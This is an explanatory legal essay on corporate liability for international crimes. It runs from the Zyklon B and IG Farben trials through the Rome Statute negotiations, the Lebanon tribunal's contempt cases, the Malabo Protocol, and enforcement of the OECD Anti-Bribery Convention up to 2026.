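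A British military court in Hamburg had already tried three men from a much smaller business, Tesch and Stabenow, in March 1946. The firm arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas for killing lice and other vermin, which the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and elsewhere. *The Zyklon B Case* reports the trial of the firm's owner Bruno Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior gassing technician Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution charged them with a war crime for supplying the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill Allied nationals.

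A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with German officers. According to the bookkeeper, the officers had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed using prussic acid instead. Tesch had suggested releasing it in a closed room, as was done with vermin, and offered to train SS men. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her people were being gassed. Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that selling a product with lawful uses was no war crime, and that other firms might have supplied Auschwitz. But in *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch had sworn that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe.

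The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged. It gave no reasons, but the judge advocate, its legal adviser, had said it must be sure the accused knew the gas was for killing human beings, so the verdict implies that both men knew. There was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. The prosecution relied on the size of the deliveries and on the fact that he ran the firm whenever Tesch travelled, for up to 200 days a year. The court acquitted Drosihn after the judge advocate advised that knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he had no power over the deliveries. The prosecution did not have to prove that Tesch wanted the prisoners dead, a point that still matters in disputes about complicity.

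IG Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, the company that marketed Zyklon B, and three of the Farben defendants sat on Degesch's board. The Farben tribunal acquitted them on the charge concerning the gas because camps also needed insecticide, so large orders did not prove that the directors knew about the murders. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, testified that in 1943 an SS man had told him of the killings and sworn him to secrecy. Because only individuals were on trial, his knowledge could not count against the directors. If Degesch itself had been on trial, the court would have needed a rule of attribution, which decides when the acts and knowledge of people in a company count as the company's own. Under many such rules, Peters's knowledge would have counted as Degesch's.

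### The break-up of IG Farben and the return of Krupp's property

The occupying powers acted against IG Farben itself without taking it to court. American forces took over its plants in their zone in July 1945. In November the Control Council adopted Law No. 9, which seized all Farben's property in Germany and transferred ownership to the Council. In the preamble, the Council accused the company of knowingly helping to build up Germany's capacity for war. The Council aimed to use some plants for reparations, destroy those useful only for war, divide ownership of the rest and end Farben's cartels.

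The four powers soon fell out and broke up IG Farben separately. In the western zones, the main successors, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, were operating as independent companies by the early 1950s. What remained of IG Farben stayed in liquidation until 2012.

Law No. 9 is weak evidence of a company being penalized for breaking international law, although some lawyers read it that way. The Council acted as Germany's government, gave Farben no hearing, and took its property almost three years before the tribunal ruled on the plunder. The Council's aim was largely disarmament. The episode does show that states which control a company's territory can dismantle the company without settling whether international law binds it.

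The penalties on the men did not last. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, confirmed the Krupp prison terms in April 1949, though the Mazal Library's record shows he altered the forfeiture clause. By then the United States wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. Flick left prison in 1950. In early 1951 John McCloy, the American high commissioner, freed Krupp and cancelled the forfeiture, reasoning that no other Nuremberg defendant had suffered one. Krupp promised in 1953 to sell his coal and steel holdings, but the Allies kept extending the deadline and he never completed the sale. The last Farben prisoners also left prison in 1951. Ter Meer, whom the tribunal had convicted over Auschwitz, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

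### Two readings of the judgments

On one reading, the trials show that international law bound the companies, even though the Allies did not prosecute them. The best support for this reading is the plunder section of the Farben judgment. The judges applied the Hague Regulations of 1907, the treaty rules that protect property in occupied territory, to "private individuals, including juristic persons", a term that covers companies. They wrote of the forced acquisitions that "such action on the part of Farben constituted a violation of the Hague Regulations", and reasoned that anyone who knowingly took part was therefore criminally responsible. The judges also noted that Farben was not before them and could not be punished "in these proceedings", which leaves open the possibility that it could have been punished in other proceedings.

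On the other reading, only the individuals were bound. The indictment charged them with acting "through the instrumentality of Farben", as if the company were a tool. The judges explained that by "Farben" they meant the "instrumentality of cohesion" in whose name the plunder took place. They also said that corporations act through individuals and that guilt is personal, and they quoted the main Nuremberg judgment: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Van Sliedregt writes that the field long kept this focus on the individual.

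That sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. The international tribunal was answering defendants who said that international law dealt only with states, so the abstract entities it meant were states, which plainly do have duties under international law. The explanation about "instrumentality" is stronger evidence, because it comes from the judges who wrote the plunder passages and suggests that they may have been using "Farben" as shorthand.

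The first reading is better for plunder, because reading the passages as shorthand does not explain their express reference to juristic persons. But it supports only a limited conclusion. Nobody appeared for Farben or argued about whether a company could break international law, so the judges never had to decide the point. The passages concern property in occupied territory, and the section on slave labour has no equally clear statement about companies. Even a rule forbidding companies to plunder would not show that a court could convict one. Vázquez makes this distinction between rules of conduct and rules about who can be held responsible for a breach. American judges later relied on both readings when victims sued companies.

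The Nuremberg judgments gave the prisoners of Monowitz no claim against Farben. One of them, Norbert Wollheim, sued the company, then in liquidation, in a Frankfurt court, which awarded him 10,000 marks under German law in 1953. The liquidators settled with other former prisoners in 1957 for about 30 million marks.

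## International and regional criminal courts with power over companies

No company stood trial at Nuremberg. In 1998, governments held a five-week conference in Rome to negotiate the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC is the permanent court in The Hague for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and the governments had to decide whether it could try companies.

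### The French proposal at Rome

France, which had made companies criminally liable in its own law four years earlier, proposed that the ICC should be able to try them too. Supporters argued that a company could afford to compensate victims, and that Nuremberg had set a precedent by declaring organisations criminal. When other delegations objected, the coordinator of the working group drafted a compromise, which van Sliedregt reproduces. The ICC could convict a company only if it had also convicted a person who controlled the company. That person must have committed the crime on the company's behalf, in the course of its activities and with its explicit consent. Companies rarely give explicit consent to such crimes, so this version would mostly have applied to firms run by their owners, such as Tesch and Stabenow, which supplied Zyklon B.

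The compromise also failed, partly because some countries, including Germany, had no criminal liability for companies, and their delegates were wary of accepting at the ICC what their own law rejected. The disagreement was harder to resolve because of complementarity, the principle that the ICC takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. A state whose law did not recognise corporate crime could not prosecute a company, so, unlike other states, it could not keep such a case away from the ICC. Delegates might have found a way round the problem, but they had many other disputes to settle, and France withdrew the proposal when time ran out.

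Biggs notes in *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors* that Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute explicitly restricts the International Criminal Court (ICC) to natural persons, meaning human beings. The ICC can still try a company's executives. But Article 25 makes them liable for assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which is hard to prove against someone who mainly wanted to make money.

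The failure at Rome shows that in 1998 too few governments wanted an international court to try companies. The main objections were about national legal systems and how the court would work with them, so the failure is weak evidence that states thought companies could not commit international crimes.

### Two media companies in contempt proceedings

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon was the first international court to try a company. The UN Security Council set it up in 2007 to try those responsible for killing the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri. Two Lebanese media companies published material about people they presented as the tribunal's confidential witnesses. New TV broadcast five episodes on its channel Al Jadeed in August 2012, and Akhbar Beirut ran articles in its newspaper *Al-Akhbar* in January 2013. In January 2014 Judge David Baragwanath charged both companies and a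 senior journalist at each with contempt, and then withdrew from the cases.

His replacement, Judge Nicola Lettieri, ruled in July 2014 that the tribunal could try only human beings for contempt. In October an appeals panel reversed him by two votes to one. When the same question came up in the Akhbar Beirut case a month later, Lettieri refused to follow the panel. A new panel, which included the two judges from the October majority, reversed him again in January 2015, this time unanimously.

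The dispute was about whether the tribunal's power to hold "any person" in contempt covered companies. *The Prosecution of Corporations before a Hybrid International Criminal Tribunal* (Ventura, 2016) sets out the October panel's reasoning. In legal writing, "person" often includes companies. The judges looked at the law of more than 40 countries and found that in most legal systems companies do not escape accountability merely because they are not human. They admitted that international law does not yet require states to make companies criminally liable, but thought such liability was "on the verge of attaining" the status of a general principle of law. They also relied on the tribunal's inherent power to protect its own proceedings, and on Lebanon's criminal code, which already made companies liable.

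The dissenting judge, Walid Akoum, thought courts should interpret criminal law strictly and resolve doubts in favour of the accused. Lettieri went further in the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on Motion Challenging Jurisdiction* (2014). He invoked the principle of no crime without law, which requires a criminal rule to specify in advance who can break it. He thought the panel had put its idea of a just result above the text, and cited Soviet and Nazi criminal law as examples of that approach. The legal commentator Jacobs (2014) had already objected to Baragwanath's view that "person" could mean one thing for contempt and another in the tribunal's statute.

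The January panel answered that it had not created or altered any crime, and had only decided whom the tribunal could try. Ventura, who worked at the tribunal, asks why, if so, the judges took such trouble to show that the companies could have foreseen being prosecuted. His question is a good one, because foreseeability is the strongest argument in both rulings. Lebanese law already exposed Lebanese companies to prosecution, so they could hardly complain of surprise. The argument from a principle only "on the verge" of becoming law is weaker, because such a principle is not yet law.

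### How the two cases ended

New TV faced two charges, one for the broadcasts and one for leaving the episodes online after a judge had ordered their removal. At trial in 2015, Lettieri acquitted the company of both but convicted Karma Al Khayat, the station's deputy head of news, of leaving the episodes online and fined her €10,000. He used a test from Lebanese law to decide whether her guilt could be attributed to the company. The prosecution had to identify a guilty individual and show that this person had authority to act in the company's name and had acted on its behalf or used its resources. Lettieri found that Al Khayat lacked this authority.

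The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Public Redacted Version of Judgment on Appeal* (2016) cleared her as well. The tribunal had emailed her the removal order, but the prosecution could not prove that it had reached her inbox rather than, for example, her junk folder. Her superior, Mariam Al Bassam, had signed for a copy of the order. But prosecutors had not charged Al Bassam or called a witness about her duties, so the presiding judge would not assume that Al Bassam could have taken the episodes down. Judge Akoum also voted to acquit the company, for different reasons. Judge Janet Nosworthy dissented and would have convicted the company based on Al Bassam's conduct.

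The prosecutor, Kenneth Scott, argued that a test requiring one guilty individual would hold small companies liable but let large, complex ones escape. The defence replied that a judge could examine several people's positions in turn, as Lettieri had done. The panel did not decide the point because Scott had not explained which employees shared the guilt in this case.

Lettieri convicted Akhbar Beirut and its editor, Ibrahim Al Amin, in July 2016. According to the American Society of International Law, the articles had included names, photographs and home addresses. The judge fined the editor €20,000 and the company €6,000, out of a possible €100,000. Neither side appealed.

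In these cases, the answer to all three questions was yes: the duty bound the company, a prosecutor could invoke it, and an international court enforced it. But the offence was interference with the court's own work, which is very different from war crimes. Opinio Juris' *Akhbar Beirut S.A.L. Guilty of Contempt, STL Found* (2016) adds that the judges borrowed Lebanon's test of attribution and so contributed nothing to a general international test. Ventura wonders what they would have done with a German company, since German law had no such test.

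States did not seem alarmed by the precedent. In 2015 the Security Council considered a draft statute for a tribunal on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The statute would have let the tribunal try companies for contempt. Russia vetoed the tribunal, but Ventura found that no country had objected to that clause.

### Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol

In June 2014, the African Union's members adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would give criminal jurisdiction to a planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights. The court could try companies for 14 crimes, including the four that the ICC tries and others common in business, such as corruption, money laundering, trafficking in hazardous waste and illegal exploitation of natural resources. Van Sliedregt finds it puzzling that forced labour is not a separate crime on the list, although it can count as a war crime or a crime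 against humanity.

The rules on companies are in Article 46C. Jessie Chella, a legal scholar writing in the ILA Reporter in 2021, traces them to a conference paper that she and Eric Colvin presented in Johannesburg in 2010. Chella and Colvin had drafted the rules for the Rome Statute, but the head of the Pan African Lawyers Union was in the audience, and his organisation used them in its draft for the African Union.

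The first clause gives the court jurisdiction over all legal persons except states. The second deals with intention, which is hard to apply to something without a mind. It allows a prosecutor to prove that a company intended a crime by showing that it was company policy "to do the act which constituted the offence". Chella expects few companies to put such a policy in writing, but the third clause allows judges to infer one where it is "the most reasonable explanation" of what the company did.

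That clause is hard to reconcile with the ordinary standard of criminal proof. Al Khayat was acquitted because an inference of guilt must be the only reasonable one, and a junk folder was another reasonable explanation. If African judges took the third clause literally, they could convict a company on an inference that would not be enough to convict its director. Chella compares the clause to the way judges work out what a legislature intended, but concedes that proving criminal intent is different. The court would do better to treat the clause as a description of what prosecutors may prove, and still require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

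The fourth clause allows a company's knowledge of a crime to be proved by showing that "actual or constructive knowledge" of the relevant information existed within the company. Constructive knowledge usually means what someone ought to have known. Under the fifth, a company can have this knowledge even if each employee has only part of the information. American courts did most to develop this idea of collective knowledge, and courts elsewhere have been wary of it. The sixth clause keeps individuals liable alongside the company.

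Article 46C does not specify whose acts count as the company's own. The judges would have to decide, for example, whether a company acts through a subcontractor's security guards.

### One company under two tests

Lawyers have two main ways of attributing a crime to a company. The first, used in the Lebanese test, is to find a guilty individual, usually a senior officer, and treat that person's conduct and state of mind as the company's. The second is to treat the organisation itself as capable of fault, which prosecutors can show through its policies, procedures or culture. Article 46C mostly follows the second approach. The two often lead to the same result when one senior person knows all the relevant facts, as the manager of Degesch did.

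They differ when knowledge is scattered. Suppose a haulage company in a country at war rents lorries and drivers to what looks like a farming business but belongs to a militia. The militia uses the lorries to take families from a minority's villages to a disused quarry at night, where it kills them. The company's contracts manager knows that the militia owns the business and has threatened to wipe out the minority. A dispatcher knows that the lorries take the families to the quarry at night, but has never heard of the militia and assumes they are fleeing the fighting. A clerk in another city pays to have blood cleaned out of the lorries without knowing where they have been, and the managing director sees only the revenue.

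Prosecutors charge the company with aiding crimes against humanity. Under the senior-officer test they will probably lose, because the director knew nothing and none of the three employees knew enough to be guilty. Some European Union laws extend the test to crimes that subordinates commit because a senior person failed to supervise them. This extension does not help the prosecutors, because no subordinate has committed a crime.

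Under Article 46C the prosecutors can combine what the manager, dispatcher and clerk knew, so the company counts as knowing that it was driving people to their deaths for a militia that wanted to kill them. The Malabo Protocol does not require someone who aids a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, so this knowledge could be enough to convict. If the offence did require intention, the prosecutors would also have to show that delivering the victims was company policy. The company could reply that it was merely disorganised, and on these facts that is a reasonable explanation.

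The senior-officer test rewards directors who avoid finding things out, and it works worst for the large companies most likely to operate across borders. But adding up what different employees know could convict a company for missing a connection that nobody in it had reason to make. Van Sliedregt suggests that a central question in such cases is whether the risk of crimes was reasonably foreseeable, which would be a sensible limit on the fifth clause. A haulier working for unknown customers in a war zone, for example, should have asked who they were and where the lorries were going, and the answers would have revealed the connection.

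There is little experience to show how well such rules would work. Australian law has long allowed prosecutors to prove a company's fault through its culture, but Chella reports that they had never won a case that way.

### Ratification, immunity and cost

The protocol enters into force only after fifteen states have ratified it. Angola deposited the first ratification on 31 May 2024, almost ten years after the African Union adopted the text. Ayuko found in *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name* that Angola's was still the only ratification in June 2026. Article 46C therefore does not bind any company, and the court that would apply it does not exist.

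The best-known objection to the protocol concerns Article 46A *bis*, which bars the court from charging serving heads of state or government and "other senior state officials based on their functions". The Rome Statute has the opposite rule, and the ICC's appeals judges held in 2019 that customary international law has never protected a head of state from an international court. The African clause arose from a dispute with the ICC, which had issued warrants for Sudan's president and brought cases against the two men who became Kenya's president and deputy president. Ayuko describes the clause as a political bargain to persuade leaders to join a court that might later try them.

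Defenders of the immunity clause can point out that it protects officials only while they are in office. Ayuko, though a critic, recommends reading the clause this narrowly, so that prosecutors could charge a former president for crimes committed in office. Some scholars also think the ICC's judges relied on too little state practice. These are fair replies on the law, but a president who can stay in power for thirty years has little reason to fear a court that must wait until he leaves office. The clause could also distort cases against companies, which it does not protect. For example, the court could convict a mining company of helping with a massacre while the minister who ordered it remained immune.

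Cost is the other main objection. Human Rights Watch's *Angola Becomes First Country to Join African Criminal Court* notes that the planned court would have 15 judges to try 14 crimes and hear human rights cases and disputes between states, while the ICC has 18 judges for four crimes. Human Rights Watch fears that expensive criminal trials would take money from the existing African human rights court. It still thinks a widely ratified court could play a crucial role, partly because the additional crimes matter so much in Africa. Schettini (2026), in *Is It Time to Reconsider the Creation of an African Criminal Court?*, considers whether Angola's example might encourage other states, but thinks the project needs adjusting to be practicable. Starting with fewer crimes would be one such adjustment, but it would not overcome governments' reluctance. That reluctance appears to be the larger obstacle,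 since even a promise of immunity has attracted only one ratification.

### Extending the ICC's power to companies

Some scholars want to reopen the question of jurisdiction over companies, which delegates dropped at Rome. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation there, argued in 2016 that complementarity has become less of an obstacle because so many countries now prosecute companies. Van Sliedregt agrees that the Rome Statute should cover companies, and would borrow the test from European Union laws on fraud against the EU's budget. A company would be liable for crimes that a person in a leading position committed for its benefit, and for those that such a person's poor supervision made possible. Unlike the 1998 compromise, this would not require the court to convict the individual first. She considers it less controversial than the Malabo model, and it probably is, though the haulage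 company would still not be liable. Others went further during the UN's treaty negotiations and called for a separate international tribunal for corporations.

Amending the Rome Statute to cover companies would be difficult. Two-thirds of its member states would have to adopt the amendment, and seven-eighths would then have to ratify it before it took effect. The amendment would also have to define a company's nationality, because the ICC normally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's nationals. Nationality could depend on where the company is registered, where its managers work or who owns it.

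A court with power over companies would need suitable punishments. At present the ICC can impose a fine or confiscate the proceeds of a crime only in addition to imprisonment, and it cannot imprison a company. Chella criticises the Malabo Protocol for having no penalties designed for companies, and suggests fines, closure of premises, forfeiture, payments to victims and dissolution. For a large company, a fine as small as Akhbar Beirut's would be trivial, while dissolution would put innocent employees out of work.

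Someone must also appear for the company. Al Amin walked out of his first hearing, and the tribunal had to assign a lawyer to him and to Akhbar Beirut. According to *Contempt Judge issues fine in case against Al-Amin and Al-Akhbar Beirut* (2016), he later refused official notice of the sentencing and did not attend. The Lebanon tribunal could try defendants in their absence, but the ICC generally requires the accused to be present at trial. An amendment would have to specify who can receive a summons for a company and what happens if the company sends nobody. It would also need a rule for when the company's usual representative is on trial too and wants to blame the company.

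Collecting the money may be harder still. LBCI (2016), a Lebanese broadcaster, reported that Al Amin and Akhbar Beirut had until 30 September 2016 to pay. According to Naharnet's *STL*, Al Amin's fine arrived in August 2018, but the company had still not paid by that October, although Lebanon was obliged to enforce the fine. The ICC likewise has no police or bailiffs and relies on member states to freeze and seize property. A company that kept its assets in states outside the ICC could ignore a judgment unless those states chose to help. As in civil claims, a judgment against a subsidiary alone would leave the parent's assets out of reach.

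## Treaties that require states to make companies liable

Treaties that require states to make companies liable under national law are the main alternative to placing duties on companies directly. The Anti-Bribery Convention requires this for bribery of foreign officials, but largely lets each state choose how to punish companies. Germany could therefore sign it in December 1997 even though German law did not hold companies criminally liable. Treaties on organised crime, corruption and atrocities have since used much the same design, as would the draft UN treaty on business and human rights.

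### The Anti-Bribery Convention

In 1977, the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to rivals whose governments tolerated such bribes and sometimes let companies deduct them from tax. The government therefore pressed the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to adopt a similar ban. The resulting convention took effect in 1999 and now has 46 parties: the 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Russia. China and India have not joined.

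The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires each party to make it a crime to bribe a foreign official in order to win business. Article 2 also requires each party to establish the liability of legal persons for such bribery "in accordance with its legal principles". Article 3 requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", a standard that covers companies as well as people, according to NYU's *Legal Person Liability is a Key Component of the Emerging Rules*. A state whose legal system does not recognise corporate crime need not introduce it, but its non-criminal sanctions on companies must meet the same standard and include fines.

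The phrase about legal principles therefore lets a state choose the kind of liability but not leave companies unpunished. Germany uses regulatory fines. In 2008 Munich prosecutors used one to obtain €395 million from the engineering group Siemens, nearly all of it confiscated profit, without convicting the company of a crime. Argentina could not punish companies for foreign bribery when it joined the convention in 2001. After years of criticism from the other parties, it passed a law in 2017 that made this possible.

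The convention also leaves attribution to each state. A state that required proof that a senior officer was guilty could comply with the text and still be unable to punish a company in which no single person knew enough, such as the haulage company that drove families to the quarry. The OECD's members have tried to narrow this gap through recommendations, which are soft law, advising states not to make a company's liability depend on convicting an individual and to hold companies liable for bribes that senior managers failed to prevent.

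### Review by other governments

Officials from all the parties sit on the Working Group on Bribery, which reviews each country in phases. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes the four phases so far. The group examines a country's legislation in the first phase and the institutions that are supposed to apply it in the second. The third and fourth concentrate on enforcement and whether the country has acted on earlier recommendations. In spring 2026 the group consulted the public on a fifth phase.

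Examiners from other governments visit the country under review and also hear from companies, academics and campaigners. The group then publishes its report. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains that the group adopts these reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto the findings. If a government does too little, the group can issue a press release or send a delegation to meet its ministers.

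The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows how the group puts pressure on states at a routine meeting. In March 2025, it decided to write to the Norwegian and Spanish justice ministers and rejected Poland's plan for improvement as insufficient. It told Germany to report again within months on reforming corporate liability, and invited Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting because Denmark's reports were late. That year it sent a delegation to Switzerland, where the law caps a company's fine at five million francs. In *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers*, the OECD (2025) called for higher fines.

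This pressure works slowly, but lawyers who advise companies take it seriously. Morrison Foerster notes that the reviews have a reputation for prompting prosecutions and new laws in many member countries. However, the group cannot fine a government, prosecute a company or order anyone else to do either.

### Uneven enforcement

By the end of 2024, the parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had punished at least 315 companies and 752 individuals in criminal proceedings for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). They had also imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. Outside the European Union, no direct duty on companies has led to comparable enforcement. International criminal courts have convicted only one company, Akhbar Beirut, and that was for contempt.

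The difference is largely practical. National prosecutors can search offices, compel witnesses and seize bank accounts without first settling whether a company is a subject of international law. The convention does not account for all of this enforcement, though. The American statute is twenty years older, and American prosecutors brought many of the largest cases. The figures also do not show how much bribery the law has prevented, because nobody knows how many bribes companies pay.

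Sixteen of the 46 parties had not reported any sanctions. The other 30 had punished someone, but not always a company. Belgium, for example, convicted five individuals between its 2013 and 2025 reviews but sanctioned no companies, Belga News Agency reported. In Italy, prosecutors had five years to bring a case against a company but 15 to bring one against a person. The Working Group found that many cases against companies had lapsed as a result, including one in which individuals still faced prosecution, according to the National Law Review.

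Most of the increase in sanctions since 2021 came from cases against companies. The OECD links this to settlements without trial, such as deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company pays a penalty and reforms itself. Over the same period, new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year to about 22. Settlements may explain part of that fall, because a company can pay to close a case that prosecutors would find much harder to prove against its managers.

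Several governments can also settle jointly with one company. Germany and the United States did this first, in the Siemens case, which cost the company about $1.6 billion. Anticor.world (2026) summarises an OECD study of 31 coordinated settlements from the Siemens case until March 2026, with sanctions of more than $33.7 billion. The system is more robust than one that relies on a single home state, because several prosecutors can often reach a company that bribes across borders.

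### When a government stops enforcing

Article 5 of the convention forbids the parties to let "national economic interest", relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence an investigation or prosecution. A British case tested this rule in December 2006, when the Serious Fraud Office dropped its inquiry into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Britain's highest court held in 2008 that the decision was lawful.

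The Working Group could not reopen the case, but it sent examiners back to Britain and repeatedly criticised British law as outdated. This pressure helped change the law for later cases. In 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery. In this case, only American prosecutors made BAE pay. The company pleaded guilty in the United States that same year to making false statements, partly in connection with the Saudi sales, and paid $400 million.

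On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, with limited exceptions, and to review existing ones. The order's stated aim was to further American "economic and national security". At the Working Group's March meeting, other parties expressed concern, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) cites press reports that some governments questioned whether the order violated the convention.

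The department resumed enforcement in June under new guidelines. Prosecutors must now consider whether the bribery harmed American companies and whether a case would advance national security. According to JD Supra's *DOJ resumes FCPA enforcement with new guidelines*, the guidelines state that national security depends "in substantial part" on American companies gaining strategic business advantages abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) describes this as a departure from earlier practice and contrasts it with Article 5.

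The guidelines are hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 5, and probably with its wording. The American government could argue in its defence that Article 5 does not mention national security. But if security includes winning contracts for ports and minerals, a prosecutor who considers it is also considering the national economic interest.

Enforcement shrank but did not stop. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and none by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices companies that sell shares or bonds to American investors. That was the lowest level since the law firm began counting in 2010. In March 2026 the department issued a new policy on corporate cases. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights Summer 2026* reports that prosecutors first used it when they declined to charge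 Balt, a medical device company that had reported itself. Balt gave up $1.2 million and reached a parallel settlement in France.

Other countries have partly filled the gap. In May 2026 a British court approved the Serious Fraud Office's first foreign-bribery settlement in nearly five years. Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty over contracts in Oman and Algeria. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that authorities in Australia and Brazil also resolved long-running investigations. But Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) found that enforcement outside the United States in 2025 came mostly from countries that were already active. There is little sign that the sixteen inactive parties are starting to enforce.

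The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act did not change during the pause, so American companies were still bound by it. But prosecutors became less likely to act, and the convention gives nobody else the power to act in their place. A competitor that lost a contract cannot invoke the convention against the company that paid the bribe, and neither can the citizens whose government bought the wrong equipment. A direct duty that came with a court and a right to bring a claim would have remained enforceable even then.

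### Corporate liability in later treaties

The UN conventions on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003) have almost identical clauses requiring each party to establish the liability of legal persons, "consistent with its legal principles". The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, a choice that the Anti-Bribery Convention leaves partly implicit. It must not replace the liability of the people who committed the offence, and the sanctions must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Both UN conventions have about 190 parties, including China and India, so nearly every government has accepted in principle that companies should be liable for serious crimes.

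Read literally, the phrase could excuse a state whose legal principles ruled out corporate liability. Few governments could plausibly claim this, since almost every legal system allows people to sue companies. The more realistic danger is that a state enacts a weak form of liability and seldom uses it. Under the corruption convention's peer review system, countries must publish a summary of the findings but can keep the full report confidential, so a government can ignore criticism much more easily than under the OECD's system.

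The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention of 2023 uses the same model for graver crimes. A group of states negotiated it outside the UN to help their police and prosecutors cooperate on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, mainly by sharing evidence and extraditing suspects. It also requires the parties to make companies liable for these crimes, again in line with their own legal principles. A state that has never prosecuted a company for such crimes may therefore have to create a way to hold companies liable, although civil or administrative penalties would be enough.

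### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

No UN treaty obliges states to punish crimes against humanity, as treaties do for genocide and torture. The International Law Commission completed draft articles for one in 2019. Draft article 6(8), which covers companies, is weaker than similar clauses in other treaties. States must take measures to establish the liability of legal persons only "where appropriate" and "subject to the provisions of [their] national law". The Commission took this wording from the UN protocol on the sale of children, which many states had already accepted.

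Both qualifications let governments avoid making companies liable. The provisions of national law include any ordinary statute, so a state could cite its existing law as the reason for doing nothing. Legal principles, by contrast, are the broad foundations of a legal system, which a government cannot easily rewrite. "Where appropriate" gives states even more latitude. The Commission's commentary accepts that a state which generally holds companies liable for crimes might still consider such liability inappropriate for crimes against humanity. The draft also lacks the requirement that sanctions on companies be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

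Negotiators could fix most of this by copying the clause from the corruption convention. A government that has accepted that wording for bribery can hardly object that its legal system cannot accommodate it for murder and enslavement. A duty that each state can decline adds little to what states may already do, though some may prefer the looser text because it would attract more ratifications. TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation that works to bring perpetrators of atrocities to justice, is campaigning for a fuller clause and proposed amendments in *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026).

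The text is not yet final. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a treaty conference, which ended five years of stagnation, according to Wetzel's *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (2026). Governments first met to prepare for the conference in January 2026 and had until 30 April to propose amendments, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Committee*. *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 proposals. The preparatory committee will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027 to combine the draft articles and these proposals into one text, and the conference is due in 2028 and 2029.

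International Law Blog's *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (2026) notes that some proposals would create a body to monitor how states carry out the convention. The Commission's draft has no such body. It would let one state take another to the International Court of Justice over a breach, but would also let states opt out. Governments have a commercial reason to complain when a rival's exporters pay bribes, but much less reason to complain when another country fails to punish a company that helped with a massacre. The convention would therefore need regular public reviews even more than the bribery treaty does.

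## National prosecutions for complicity in international crimes

Prosecutors in many countries can act without a new treaty because genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity are already offences under their national law. Anyone who helps to commit one of these crimes can be guilty of complicity. This is usually the charge that fits businesspeople, who are more likely to have paid an armed group, sold it weapons or asked an army to protect an oilfield than to have killed anyone themselves. The duty comes from national law, and a national court enforces it in a case brought by a prosecutor or sometimes a victim.

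### The steps of a case

The court first needs jurisdiction over events in another country. Nationality is the simplest basis, since many states let their courts try their own citizens, and often their own companies, for serious crimes abroad. Universal jurisdiction lets a state try a foreigner for crimes against other foreigners on foreign soil, on the ground that such crimes concern every state. Governments often restrict it, and some require the suspect to be in the country. Swedish prosecutors needed their government's permission to charge two executives of Lundin Oil over the war in Sudan. One was a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland, and Sweden's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that Swedish courts could try him.

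Prosecutors must prove that the main crime happened, because nobody can be an accomplice to a crime that did not. They don't have to convict the people who committed it or even name them. The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Prosecution for complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* attributes the main crimes to unknown people in the Sudanese government, its army and an allied militia. But prosecutors need evidence of the attacks, often decades later. In the Lundin case, a new civil war kept investigators out of the area.

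Prosecutors must then prove that the accused helped. International tribunals have generally asked whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime, while Swedish law asks whether the accused furthered it by advice or action. This is easy to show when a trader delivered the chemical that went into the shells, but much harder when a company asked for protection and an army burned villages.

After applying the mental test, which causes the most argument, the court may have to attribute the crime to a company. France uses a form of the senior-officer test, under which a company is liable for crimes that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. Swedish courts cannot convict a company, but they can fine it and confiscate what it gained from a crime. Colombia has no criminal liability for companies, so prosecutors can charge only the managers. The penalties are prison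 for people and fines or confiscation for companies.

### Knowledge, purpose and indifference

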